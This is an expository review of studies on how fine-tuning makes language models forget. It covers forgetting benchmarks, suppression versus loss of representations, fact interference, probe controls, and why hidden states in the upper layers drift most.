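Large language models usually go through several stages of training after pretraining. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) used 12 public sets of multiple-choice questions to measure what nearly 30 models had forgotten after one of these stages. They scored the models' answers and did not probe the hidden states.

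Like Wallat and colleagues, they compared answers one by one and counted losses and gains separately, because new correct answers can hide losses in an overall accuracy score. Some of the earlier correct answers were lucky guesses, so Harmon and colleagues subtract the share of questions that would seem forgotten by chance:

chance forgetting = (1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b)

where a and b are the accuracies before and after training, and k is the number of options. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and the model gets no new questions right. The formula gives 2% for chance, which leaves 8% as genuine forgetting. Harmon and colleagues give about 6% for a similar example, which doesn't match their formula.

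The table gives some of their results as percentages of all questions, after correcting for guessing. "Gained" questions are those that a model got right only after the new training.

| Model | New training | Known before | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Following instructions | 50.2% | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Following instructions | 72.3% | 6.7% | 8.2% |
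| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Following instructions | 54.5% | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | More pretraining, on code | 60.4% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| INTELLECT-2, 32 billion | Reasoning | 79.0% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| OpenMath2, 8 billion | Mathematics | 54.5% | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Instruction training made the smaller Qwen2.5 model lose about 17% of its previously correct answers, and the larger one about 9%. Both gained more correct answers than they lost, so their overall accuracy rose. OpenMath2 lost more than half of its previously correct answers. INTELLECT-2 lost 1.3%, but Harmon and colleagues suspect that it hardly changed during its extra training. If so, that figure roughly indicates how much apparent forgetting comes from random variation in the answers.

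Even so, these percentages may overstate the loss of knowledge. Harmon and colleagues read individual answers and found that some models trained on code gave a number when the answer should have been a letter, or put the answer inside a computer program. Models that had done extra pretraining on code also seemed to forget much more when the prompt contained only an instruction than when it included worked examples.

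## Is the knowledge gone, or has the model stopped using it?

A model that gives a number where the answer should be a letter may still encode the answer. Fine-tuning can change what a model writes without removing the underlying knowledge, and longer fine-tuning can then remove that too. Luo and colleagues, whose English and French experiment appears in the first section, measured how far apart these two stages are. They mainly used an artificial grammar so that they could delete some of its rules and track exactly those.

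### An artificial grammar with half its rules deleted

The grammar builds each sequence as a tree. It starts with one of 24 symbols, replaces it with a pair of symbols, replaces each of those with another pair, and continues for four levels, which gives 16 symbols at the bottom. The model receives only these 16 symbols, as tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six possible pairs at each level, and each replacement is a rule. The six pairs work like synonyms for the symbol. No pair stands for two symbols, so a model that has learned the rules can work out the whole tree from the tokens.

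Luo and colleagues pretrained a four-layer decoder-only model on 128 million of these sequences. The grammar allows more than 11 trillion, so the model had to learn the rules instead of memorising examples. They then fine-tuned it for up to ten million steps on sequences that used only three of the six rules for each symbol. Fine-tuning introduced no new rules and did not explicitly penalise the model for using the other three.

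Someone who moves to a town where everyone says "sofa" may stop saying "couch" but still understand it. Luo and colleagues tested whether the model still used its earlier knowledge and whether it still had that knowledge.

| Test | What it measures | After early suppression | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | How often the model's own sequences use deleted rules | Near zero, down from one half | Near zero |
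| Hidden-state similarity | Whether the final hidden state stays the same when a deleted rule replaces a kept one in the input | Close to 1 | Much lower |
| Prediction | How well the model predicts an allowed last token after a context full of deleted rules | Close to the best possible | Worse |
| Linear probe | Whether a probe trained only on kept rules can identify the symbol behind a deleted one | Close to 100% | Much lower |

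Early in fine-tuning, the model almost stopped writing deleted rules. The other three measures changed only after orders of magnitude more steps. The hidden-state similarity fell towards the value for two inputs with different symbols, so the model treated the deleted pairs less and less as synonyms of the kept ones.

Unlike a probe, the prediction test shows that the model was still using the deleted rules to interpret its input. Luo and colleagues also gave the model the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, and let it generate the rest. The model wrote the second half almost entirely with kept rules, and the result usually fitted the first half. Much later in fine-tuning, the second half often no longer fitted the first, but almost only when the first half contained deleted rules.

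Rules at the bottom of the tree disappeared from the model's output first, and rules at the top last. The time to suppress a rule was roughly proportional to

k^(ℓ/2)

where k is the number of rules kept for each symbol and ℓ is the level, counted from the bottom. With three kept rules, suppression at the top level takes about five times as long as at the bottom. Deleting a bottom-level rule makes particular next tokens much less likely, whereas deleting a top-level rule shifts the probability of any one token only slightly, so it gives a weaker training signal.

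Luo and colleagues derive the formula for a simplified model with fixed hidden states, but justify the link between signal strength and time only for the bottom level. A linear approximation of the network, when fine-tuned, suppressed the bottom rules as fast as the real network did, but suppressed the higher rules more slowly. Early suppression therefore seems to involve some change in how the network computes its hidden states, as well as in how the output head uses them.

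### Why representations last longer

Luo and colleagues attribute the long delay to the difference between steady and random changes in the weights. At each step, a batch of training examples pushes every weight partly in the direction that the fine-tuning data favours overall, and partly in a direction that varies from batch to batch. The optimiser they used, Adam, keeps the size of each update close to the learning rate. If the updates to a weight all point the same way, they add up:

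distance moved ≈ learning rate × steps

If their directions vary at random, most of them cancel out, as in a random walk:

distance moved ≈ learning rate × √steps

After 10,000 steps, updates that all push a weight in the same direction have moved it 100 times as far as random updates of the same size. On this account, the consistent updates suppress the deleted rules. Once the model has stopped writing those rules, only random updates keep moving the weights in directions that matter for the rules' representations, so the representations degrade gradually.

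Lowering the learning rate would test this explanation. At a tenth of the rate, a steady push needs 10 times as many steps to move a weight a given distance, and noise needs 100 times as many. If suppression takes 1,000 steps and representation loss takes a million at the original rate, they should take 10,000 and 100 million steps at the lower rate.

Luo and colleagues tested this with three learning rates spanning a tenfold range. The suppression curves coincided when plotted against the number of steps times the learning rate, and the representation loss curves did so when plotted against the number of steps times the square of the learning rate. Late in training, the total distance the weights had moved also followed this second scaling, growing with the square root of the number of steps.

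In another experiment, the training loss ignored any wrong token at least 3,000 times less probable than the model's top choice. Training therefore stopped suppressing the deleted rules once they were that improbable, but their representations decayed on the same schedule as with the original loss. This means the continued suppression did not cause the later decay.

Two ways of controlling the weights affected the slow stage without delaying the fast one. Weight decay, which shrinks most weights slightly at every step, made the representations disappear sooner if it was strong enough. A weak pull towards the pretrained weights delayed the disappearance of the representations, and a strong pull kept the linear probe's accuracy close to 100% for the whole run. The model still stopped writing the deleted rules even with the strong pull, so suppressing a rule evidently requires only a small change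 to the weights.

This slow stage may help explain why BERT's loss of word-order information depended more on the number of weight updates than on the variety of examples. But noise cannot be the only cause, because the task affected how much was lost even when the amount of data was equal.

Most sequential fine-tuning also introduces new material, which this experiment deliberately left out. Luo and colleagues also ran a version in which they replaced all the rules at one level with new ones. The model's accuracy first fell to what was possible from the levels below the change, and the model then relearned the changed level and those above it. Their tests used only the new grammar, so they could not show whether the model had lost the old rules. Training on new tasks may work directly against old representations and destroy them much faster than noise does.

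The results also do not show which layers forget first, because the main similarity score uses only the final hidden state and the linear probe's score is the highest from any layer. The similarity score does show that knowledge of the deleted rules survives in the final hidden state long after the outputs change. When the probe's score eventually falls, no layer still matches the original best, but the upper layers may have lost accuracy before the others.

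### Languages and code

In the experiment with English and French, the representations reached their turning point at about 100 steps, after roughly 3.3 million tokens of English. That is a thousandth of the text the model had processed in pretraining.

Luo and colleagues tested the model's comprehension of French by comparing the final hidden state for each sentence with the one for the same sentence with its inner words shuffled. After about 100 steps, the two states became much more similar, which suggests that the model was becoming less able to distinguish French sentences from shuffled French words.

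A second test measured whether French text still helped the model predict an English sentence that followed it. Early in fine-tuning, a relevant French context helped as much as an English one. After the turning point, it helped barely more than unrelated French sentences. By the end, the model used French context only slightly better than a model never trained on French. A model trained on English and Turkish, which are much less alike than English and French, behaved similarly.

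This is good evidence for two stages in natural language, but weaker evidence for their cause. Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate only in the grammar experiments, so they did not test whether noise caused the loss of French. English text may also push the weights in directions that systematically damage French, especially in a model with only 34 million parameters.

They looked for the same pattern in the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. They fine-tuned them on Python code that used only one style of indentation or one way of inserting values into text, although the models had learned several in pretraining. The two stages were distinct only in some cases. Fine-tuning lasted 30,000 steps at a fairly low learning rate, so some representations may not have had time to decay. It is also unclear how much knowledge a model needs to recognise another indentation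 style, since the style is visible in the code.

### When new facts outweigh old ones

Individual facts seem to be forgotten in a different way from whole languages or sets of rules. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it could not. Its accuracy on other facts, which it had reliably recalled before this training, rose to 93% while it learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When the training data contained only facts the model could already recall, accuracy ended at about 96%.

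One experiment tested what made new facts harmful by assigning invented places to real countries. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, and two further sets fell in between. The table shows how similar the names' last-layer hidden states were to those of real cities before fine-tuning, and how much accuracy on real places fell after training on 10,000 invented ones.

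| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced with noise | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced with noise | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million invented places, the fall was 39 points when the places had realistic names and at most 4 points when they had random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so a simple lack of capacity cannot explain the difference.

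Kaplan and colleagues explain it with a simple model of memory. It links a key (the hidden state for a subject such as Milan) to a direction that represents the answer, Italy. All the links share one weight matrix. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when another country's score overtakes Italy's. This leads to a forgetting law:

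probability of forgetting ≈ g(m / (η √(S / d)))

Here m is the right answer's lead over its nearest rival before fine-tuning, η is the learning rate and d is the number of values in a hidden state. S is the number of new facts multiplied by the average squared overlap between their keys and the old key. The function g is decreasing, so a larger lead makes forgetting less likely. Quadrupling the number of new facts at the same average squared overlap has the same effect as halving the lead.

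The law fits the order of the four conditions in the table. It also fits a separate finding that accuracy fell more on facts the model had known less reliably, from about 64% to 43%. But Kaplan and colleagues intend it only to predict which cases involve more forgetting, and it doesn't fit one comparison between their experiments well. If overlap means the similarity in the table, a million random identifiers should give a value of S at least 20 times as high as 10,000 name-like names, and so cause more forgetting. They caused much less (4 points against 10.3). Hidden states often share a large common component, which may inflate the similarity of unrelated names, so the law probably needs a measure of overlap that removes that component.

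The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed, but the hidden states of real places drifted during training. At layer 14 of 28, their average cosine distance from their original values was about 0.11 after training on name-like places and 0.05 after training on random identifiers.

In this model of memory, the link between Milan and Italy stays in the matrix after new facts are learned, but the combined effect of other links outweighs it. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the forgetting they measured may similarly be a failure of recall. They tested answers and drift, but did not train new probes to check whether the hidden state for Milan still indicated Italy.

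Pulling the weights towards an earlier version of the model raised final accuracy only from 78% to 81%. Penalising changes in the model's output probabilities instead raised it to 91%. This is consistent with the grammar experiments, where pulling on the weights protected representations but did not stop the outputs from changing. Methods that preserve knowledge inside a model may therefore do little to preserve its answers.

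### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

Ye and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 54% on facts about rare entities, while their probe scored 84%. This gap suggests that models encode facts they often fail to state. The probe uses the hidden state at the end of a question and a proposed answer to predict whether the answer is right. Its score is the average probability it gives to correct answers, using the best layer, not its accuracy.

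The probe's score also hardly depended on how common an entity was. It was 82% for common entities, although the model answered 87% of those questions correctly. If the score measured how well the model knew each fact, it should have been clearly higher for common entities than for rare ones.

A second classifier from the same study allows a fairer comparison, because it picks one of the four answer options. It answered 76% of the questions about rare entities correctly, 22 points more than the model. But it also scored 20 points higher than the model (53% against 33%) on a set of questions about events after the model's release, which the model could not have learned about. On a second such set, the two scored almost the same.

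Some of the apparent hidden knowledge may therefore come from clues in the questions and options. The comparison is also imperfect because Ye and colleagues had removed any recent question that a model could answer without seeing the options, which would tend to lower the model's score.

Research on unlearning, which tries to make models forget chosen material, also finds a gap between outputs and hidden states. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained decoders on each layer's hidden states and recovered material that the models' answers no longer revealed. They tested the decoders on items not used to train them, but did not report the same test on a model that had never learned the material.

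### Recovered or relearned?

That missing comparison matters because a probe or decoder can learn the material it is meant to detect during its own training. The risk is even greater when the whole model is retrained. High scores are therefore hard to interpret by themselves, including those from fresh probes on BERT's last layer after five tasks and the recovery to 96% accuracy in an experiment on invented biographies, covered in a later section.

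The most direct way to prevent a probe from learning the old material itself is to leave that material out of its training. Luo and colleagues trained their linear probe only on kept rules, so it succeeded on a deleted pair only if the model still represented that pair in the same way as its kept synonyms. A high score is therefore convincing, but a low one could mean that the model now represents deleted rules in a separate form. A fresh probe trained on the deleted rules could detect that form, but it might also learn the rules itself. Using both probes would give a lower and an upper estimate of what linear probes can recover.

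The best control for retraining is a model that never learned the old material but is otherwise the same. Suppose 50 steps of retraining bring the fine-tuned model to 90% accuracy and the control to 80%. Only the 10-point difference is evidence that the fine-tuned model retained the old material.

Luo and colleagues used this control for French. Their model recovered its French almost immediately after 100 steps of English-only training, but after 1,000 steps or more it needed nearly as much training on French as a model pretrained only on English. The English-only model still learned French faster than a model with random weights, because some of what it had learned about English also helped with French. If the fine-tuned model had been compared only with a model with random weights, this benefit from English would have looked like retained knowledge of French.

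In the grammar experiments, between the fast and slow stages, the model relearned deleted rules at the upper three levels faster than a model with random weights learned them. This may not mean that the model had retained the rules, because a model pretrained only on the kept rules might also have learned the deleted ones quickly. Luo and colleagues did not test such a model, and they ran the comparison with only one random seed.

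Slow relearning is ambiguous too, because the number of steps needed to restore a behaviour depends on both how much knowledge remains and how strongly fine-tuning has suppressed it. In the grammar experiments, relearning began to take longer while the linear probe was still almost perfect. Continued fine-tuning was making the deleted rules less and less probable, so the model needed more training to start using them again. At the lowest level, relearning always took longer than learning from scratch, even when the representations were intact.

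Testing on held-out items works better for isolated facts, such as people's birthplaces, than for grammar or topic classification, where a probe can learn general patterns from its training items. A comparison model is more important for those two tasks.

Tests that involve no further training avoid the problem. One measures whether a relevant French context helps the model predict English text, and another adds worked examples to the prompt. When Ye and colleagues put five solved questions before each test question, the smallest OLMo 2 model's accuracy on rare entities rose from 54% to 63%. The examples concerned other entities, so they are unlikely to have supplied the missing facts. Some of the improvement may still reflect more consistent answering, because the model also chose the same option more often when asked repeatedly.

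## Why do hidden states change more near the output?

In most of the experiments so far, fine-tuning changed the hidden states of the upper layers more than those of the lower layers, whether or not any information disappeared. There are three main explanations: small changes may add up from layer to layer, the upper layers may specialise in the task being trained, or a new output head may disturb the layers beneath it. Two further accounts describe how such changes could lead to forgetting, either through interference in the output head or through features that fade, overlap or are no longer used. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they make different predictions about where the weights change and whether information is lost.

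### Changes that add up

A change in a low layer carries through to every layer above it. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* analyses this with a simplified model that has no attention and no non-linear steps:

X(ℓ) = (I + W(ℓ)) X(ℓ − 1)

Here X(ℓ) holds the hidden states after layer ℓ, W(ℓ) is the layer's weight matrix, and the identity matrix I passes the previous hidden states through unchanged. Suppose fine-tuning adds ΔW(ℓ) to each weight matrix. Subtracting the old equation from the new one gives the drift D(ℓ):

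D(ℓ) = (I + W(ℓ)) D(ℓ − 1) + ΔW(ℓ) X′(ℓ − 1)

where X′ stands for the new hidden states. The first term is drift from the layers below, and the second is what this layer adds. If every W has a norm of at most δ and every ΔW a norm of at most ε, both small, the drift after L layers is at most about

L × ε × (1 + δ)^(L − 1) × ‖X(0)‖

This limit on the drift rises with depth even if fine-tuning changes every layer equally. The drift comes closer to the limit the more the layers' shifts point in the same direction. Suppose a model has 12 layers, its hidden states keep a constant length, and each layer adds a shift of 5% of that length.

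| | Drift at layer 3 | Drift at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| All shifts in the same direction | 15% | 60% |
| All shifts at right angles to one another | 9% | 17% |

In the second row, the drift grows with the square root of the number of layers. Relative drift grows less with depth if the hidden states also get longer. If they were twice as long at layer 12 as at layer 3, and the shifts stayed the same size, the figures for layer 12 would halve to 30% and 9%. With shifts at right angles, relative drift would then be no greater at layer 12 than at layer 3.

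If changes accumulate from layer to layer, changes in the lower layers alone can have their largest effect near the output. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) reports a similar case. The researchers trained small sets of selected LoRA parameters, mostly in the lower layers, in Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. They then applied the output head to every layer's hidden states and compared the 25 top-ranked tokens before and after training. The rankings changed most in the later layers. Randomly chosen parameters changed by similar amounts but had almost no effect on the models' predictions, so the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

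The greater loss of word order in ALBERT's upper layers may be another example, since all its layers share the same weights.

*Spurious Forgetting* also measured drift in a real network. The experimenters pretrained a model on 100,000 invented biographies and fine-tuned it on questions about those people, then on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the second fine-tuning, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The main direction in which the hidden states varied also shifted, apparently starting in the bottom layers and spreading upwards. To test whether the model still held the facts, the experimenters retrained it on half the original questions. It then answered nearly all of the other half correctly. When they repeated the test at the end of the second fine-tuning, it answered 96% of them correctly. The retraining could not have taught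 the model those answers, so it had lost few or none of the facts when its accuracy fell, even though its hidden states had drifted.

### Upper layers that specialise

During pretraining, the upper layers prepare the prediction of the next token. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tried to predict that token directly from each layer of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Accuracy stayed below 5% for the first 50 layers, then rose above 60% within the last 14 on one benchmark. The upper layers therefore do much to convert information into a form the output head can use.

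One possible explanation is that the upper layers specialize in the pretraining task, predicting the next token. If the new task is to label reviews, predicting the next token no longer reduces the training loss, so fine-tuning can overwrite the weights used for it. The lower layers handle more general features of the text, which both tasks need. If this explanation is right, hidden states should change most near the output, and that change should be larger when the new objective has little in common with pretraining.

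In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues compared BERT's attention maps before and after fine-tuning on seven tasks. These maps show how much each token draws on every other token. The last two layers changed most on every task except QQP, and Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that these layers encode task-specific features. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) repeated the comparison using only the part of attention that can affect a layer's output, and again the last two layers changed most.

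However, an attention map depends on both the hidden states entering a layer and the layer's own weights. Changes in the hidden states passed up from lower layers could therefore alter the top layers' maps most, even if the top layers had not specialised. *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* (2019) avoids this problem by varying the weights of one group of layers at a time. Moving the lower layers' weights along their fine-tuning path affected the loss less than doing the same with the upper layers' weights, which suggests that the new task depends more on changes in the upper layers.

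Differences between training objectives are better evidence for specialisation, because accumulation alone does not predict them. Fine-tuning BERT on question answering removed more than twice as many facts as masked-word training on text from the same dataset. Merchant and colleagues also found that training on dependency parsing changed deeper parts of BERT than training on SQuAD or MNLI did. But a change of objective can't be the whole explanation, because masked-word training is also a pretraining task for BERT and still removed facts, mainly from the last layer.

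### A new output head

When developers replace the output head with a new classifier, its weights usually start at random. Suppose the head has a weight vector v, predicts v · h from the hidden state h, and trains on the squared difference from the correct value y. The gradient of the loss with respect to h is

2 (v · h − y) v

The gradient therefore points along v, regardless of what h encodes. Because v starts out random, training initially pushes the layers beneath the head in an arbitrary direction. The head learns at the same time, and it adapts to hidden states that have already moved.

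Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues developed this explanation for image models in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a two-step method that first trains only the head and then trains the whole network. In one experiment, ordinary fine-tuning moved the network's final features by an average of 0.0188, compared with 0.0011 for the two-step method. Across ten test sets that differed from the training images, average accuracy was 59% with ordinary fine-tuning and 69% with the two-step method.

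Their theory also predicts that the features of unfamiliar images change less than those of familiar ones, which makes the two sets of features inconsistent with each other. But the measured change for unfamiliar images was 0.0167, only 11% less than for familiar ones.

Ramasesh and colleagues found that training a new head by itself for up to five passes reduced forgetting in three kinds of image network and hardly affected accuracy on the new task. However, *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) reports that stopping before the head has fully converged can give better results on the new task. This may be because the gradient in the formula disappears when v · h already equals y, so the layers beneath stop adapting.

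A random head can explain why hidden states change a lot, but not why they change most near the output. In the simplified residual model, backpropagation through each layer multiplies the gradient by the transpose of I + W. If every W has a norm of at most 0.05, the gradient after layer 1 of a 12-layer model is between 57% and 171% as large as the gradient after layer 12. The random head therefore disturbs the lower layers about as strongly as the upper ones, and the greater drift at the top would have to come from accumulation or something else. A new head also cannot explain drift in decoder-only models that keep their original head during fine-tuning.

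### Gradients and weight changes in real transformers

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens as it passes down through the layers, so the lower layers change less. They did not measure gradients, and the results of studies that measured them are mixed.

In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) compared a failed and a successful run of fine-tuning a 24-layer BERT on RTE. In the failed run, only the top layers had sizeable gradients. In the successful run, gradients were small for about the first 70 steps and then grew, ending nearly 100 times as large as in the failed run. Gradients that fade before they reach the lower layers therefore seem to be a symptom of failed training rather than a normal part of fine-tuning.

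The architecture also affects which layers have the largest gradients. *NormFormer* (2021) measured gradients in 12-layer models at the start of pretraining. The later layers had much larger gradients when the model normalised (rescaled) its hidden states after each part of a layer, as BERT does, but the earlier layers did when it normalised them before each part. The training data can also change the pattern. *What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking* (2024) found larger and more uneven gradients when training answers lacked reasoning steps. In image models, *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) found that the input embedding had the largest gradients relative to the size of its weights.

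Gradient size may not matter much, because most language models are trained with Adam or a close variant, and these optimizers can change a layer a lot even when its gradients are small.

Direct measurements of weight changes give more support to the idea that the upper layers change most:

- Zhao and colleagues found that attention weights in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 changed by about 0.05 in the early layers and more than 0.10 in the last.
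- Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, fine-tuned more than 1,000 models and also found that weight changes grew towards the output. Improvements in accuracy, however, correlated best with changes about 60% of the way up.
- *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) reports the largest changes at both ends of the model, in the input embeddings and the output head, followed by feed-forward weights in layers 21 to 23. These are totals for whole matrices, so the size of the embedding and head matrices may explain part of the result.
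- In a 24-layer BERT, *LayerNorm* (2024) found that the weights that changed most, on average, were usually those that rescale each number in the hidden state at the end of a layer. Such rescaling can cause drift without any loss of information.

Larger weight changes do not always mean larger changes in the hidden states. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) compared pretrained models with versions trained further to follow instructions or to reason. The researchers placed each layer's representations on a low-dimensional map and measured how far they had moved. Weight changes were spread across the layers, and the median rank correlation between weight change and movement on the map was −0.014 across 12 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues found that layers with larger weight changes had less similar hidden states before and after training (a correlation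 of −0.79 between weight change and similarity). But any two quantities that change steadily with depth will correlate across layers, so this does not show that one causes the other.

Zhao and colleagues' CKA scores are a better test of simple accumulation. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the score between pretrained and instruction-trained hidden states stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last of the 64 layers. For small changes, 1 minus the score grows roughly with the square of the drift. If every layer contributed equally to the drift, the score at layer 56 would be about 0.95. Even if weight changes doubled over the upper half of the model, as they roughly did in the smaller OLMo 2, the score there would be about 0.96.

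Something else must therefore happen in the last few layers. One possibility is specialisation, and another is that CKA responds to a few very large directions that dominate the hidden states there. Zhao and colleagues found that, both before and after instruction training, the hidden states became much larger and varied in fewer directions in roughly the last fifth of the network.

### Interference in the output head

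A model can also forget without any change in its features. Ramasesh and colleagues show how with their frozen-feature model, which keeps the features fixed during the second task and trains only the final weights θ. The output for an input x is

f(x) = θ · g(x)

where g(x) is the list of features for that input. One update on a new input x′ changes θ by −η × g(x′) × ∂L/∂f, where η is the learning rate and ∂L/∂f is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output on x′. The output on an old input x therefore changes by

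Δf(x) = −η × (g(x) · g(x′)) × ∂L/∂f

Suppose g(x) = (1, 0), g(x′) = (0.6, 0.8), the learning rate is 0.5 and the gradient is −1. The output on the new input x rises by 0.5, and the output on the old input x′ rises by 0.3 as a side effect. If g(x′) were (0, 1) instead, at right angles to g(x), the old output would not change.

Overlapping features do no harm if the new task requires the same answers, since the updates then help the old task too. Ramasesh and colleagues therefore expected forgetting to be worst when tasks are moderately similar. When they mixed images and labels from an old task into a dissimilar new one in different proportions, forgetting peaked at an intermediate mix. In another test, they rotated the new task's features so that these barely overlapped with the old ones. The network forgot much less, even though the final weights still changed a great deal.

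This model fits the finding by Zheng and colleagues that freezing the head's old weights prevented much of the forgetting on CLINC150. It also resembles the forgetting law that Kaplan and colleagues proposed for facts, which depends on a similar overlap. But Ramasesh and colleagues assumed frozen features because they had already found that most of the change was near the output. Their model therefore shows what such a change can do but doesn't explain why it happens there.

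Calculations based on single updates may also fail over a whole training run. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) measured how small weight changes affected a model's preference for the correct answer to each of a set of facts. A linear model predicted the effects of other small changes with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five predictions of forgetting based on it failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times as large as the largest they had used to check the linear model. The linear model did not assume fixed features, but the same limit probably applies to the overlap formula, which is exact only while the features stay fixed.

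### Features that fade, overlap or go unread

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe changes to individual features inside the hidden states. They treat each feature, such as "yellow" in an image model, as a direction φ. Training can rotate this direction or change its length. Either can reduce the feature's capacity, which measures how cleanly the hidden state represents it:

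Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including feature i itself. If there are only two, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each has a capacity of 1. If the second rotates to (0.6, 0.8), the first feature's capacity falls to 0.74. If the first then fades to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.41. A feature can also rotate but keep its full capacity, while later layers still read it along its old direction. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment, and retraining the later layers can repair it.

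A linear probe can sometimes read a feature perfectly even when the feature is not at right angles to all the others, although they say that this is impossible. In the example, a probe with weights (2, −1.5) gives exactly 1 for the faded first feature and 0 for the second. Its larger weights would amplify any noise in the hidden states, though, and no linear probe can separate every feature if there are more features than dimensions. Reduced capacity therefore makes a feature harder to read but does not necessarily mean that information is lost.

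Masip and colleagues expect forgetting to be worse in deeper networks, because a feature keeps its direction only if all the layers that compute it stay coordinated, and a change in any one of them can weaken it. In an artificial network trained on five tasks in turn, adding more linear layers reduced the capacity of old features. The reduction was severe when all the tasks activated the same features but relied on different ones, and milder when they activated separate sets. This experiment compared networks of different depths, so it does not show that the upper layers of a given network lose more than the lower ones.

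In a small experiment, Masip and colleagues trained a vision transformer, an image model built like a language model, on five pairs of image classes in turn. They used a second network to identify features and follow them through training. Near the output, the features that mattered most for earlier tasks faded, but they did not overlap much more. In two earlier layers, features gained capacity.

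To test whether misalignment was the cause, they built new output heads from the features' updated directions. This restored accuracy on the first task but made little difference to the others, so they concluded that fading was the main cause. However, they built the heads from an approximate list of features instead of training new probes, which might have recovered more accuracy.

### Lost information or only drift?

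Accumulation alone makes hidden states drift but does not remove information from them. In the simplified residual model, a layer whose weight matrix has a norm below 1 is invertible, so its input can be recovered exactly from its output. A stack of such layers is also invertible, both before and after fine-tuning, so a linear probe could compensate for any amount of drift at any depth. In a real transformer, non-linear steps can discard information, so this model is only a guide to small changes.

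*Spurious Forgetting* gives another reason to expect little loss. If a layer's weight change is at right angles to its old weights, the layer's output stays the same along its original directions. But this seems to hold only for the bottom layers. The bound for the whole stack is also weak evidence. It limits the overlap between the drift and the hidden states' main direction, but the drift itself would not exceed that limit, so the overlap would stay within it whichever direction the drift took.

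The table shows what each explanation predicts for a fresh linear probe.

| Explanation | Change in the hidden states | Fresh probe for old information |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Drift grows with depth | Little change |
| Specialisation | Drift is greatest in the layers closest to the old objective | Worse for information the new task does not need |
| New output head | Arbitrary drift in the layers beneath the head | Usually little change |
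| Interference in the head | None in the features | No change |
| Fading or overlap | Features become weaker or harder to separate | Worse, especially if features vanish |
| Readout misalignment | Features move but remain distinct | No change |

Specialisation can make a model lose information because training may favour similar hidden states for inputs that need the same answer. For example, part-of-speech training moved different uses of prepositions closer together. But old information disappears only if a layer's new update cancels it or is large enough to obscure it.

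Word-order accuracy at BERT's last layer fell from 83% to 54% after training on QQP, a drop too large for simple accumulation to explain. Specialisation and fading both fit better, and both could be true, since fading may be how a specialising layer loses a feature it no longer needs.

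## Do the upper layers cause the forgetting?

Hidden states usually change most in the upper layers, but this does not show that changes to those layers' weights cause forgetting. To find the cause, experimenters have to control the weights, for example by freezing some layers while the model trains on a new task or resetting them to their earlier weights afterwards. Resets in image networks point to the upper layers. Freezing experiments point to the lower layers in one language model and to the upper layers in a model that handles both images and text. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments tested different claims.

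### Drift, resets and freezing

Hidden states may drift most in the upper layers even if resetting those layers would not restore performance on the old task, or freezing them would not have preserved it. A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Its lower layer multiplies the input by a, and its upper layer multiplies the result by b. The input is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and the model predicts "favourable" if the output is positive. Both weights start at 1.

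| Lower weight a | Upper weight b | Old task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Right |
| −1 | 1 | Wrong |
| 1 | −1 | Wrong |
| −1 | −1 | Right |

Suppose training on a new task flips the sign of only the lower layer's weight. The hidden states after both layers then change. Resetting the upper layer does nothing, because its weight never changed. Resetting the lower layer restores performance on the old task, and so does retraining the upper layer until its weight, b, is −1. Freezing the lower layer during training on the new task would have prevented the forgetting.

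If training flips both weights, the model still gets the old task right, but it gets the task wrong if only one layer is reset. A reset can therefore fail because the layers have adapted to each other, even if the change to the reset layer contributed to the forgetting.

### Resets in image networks

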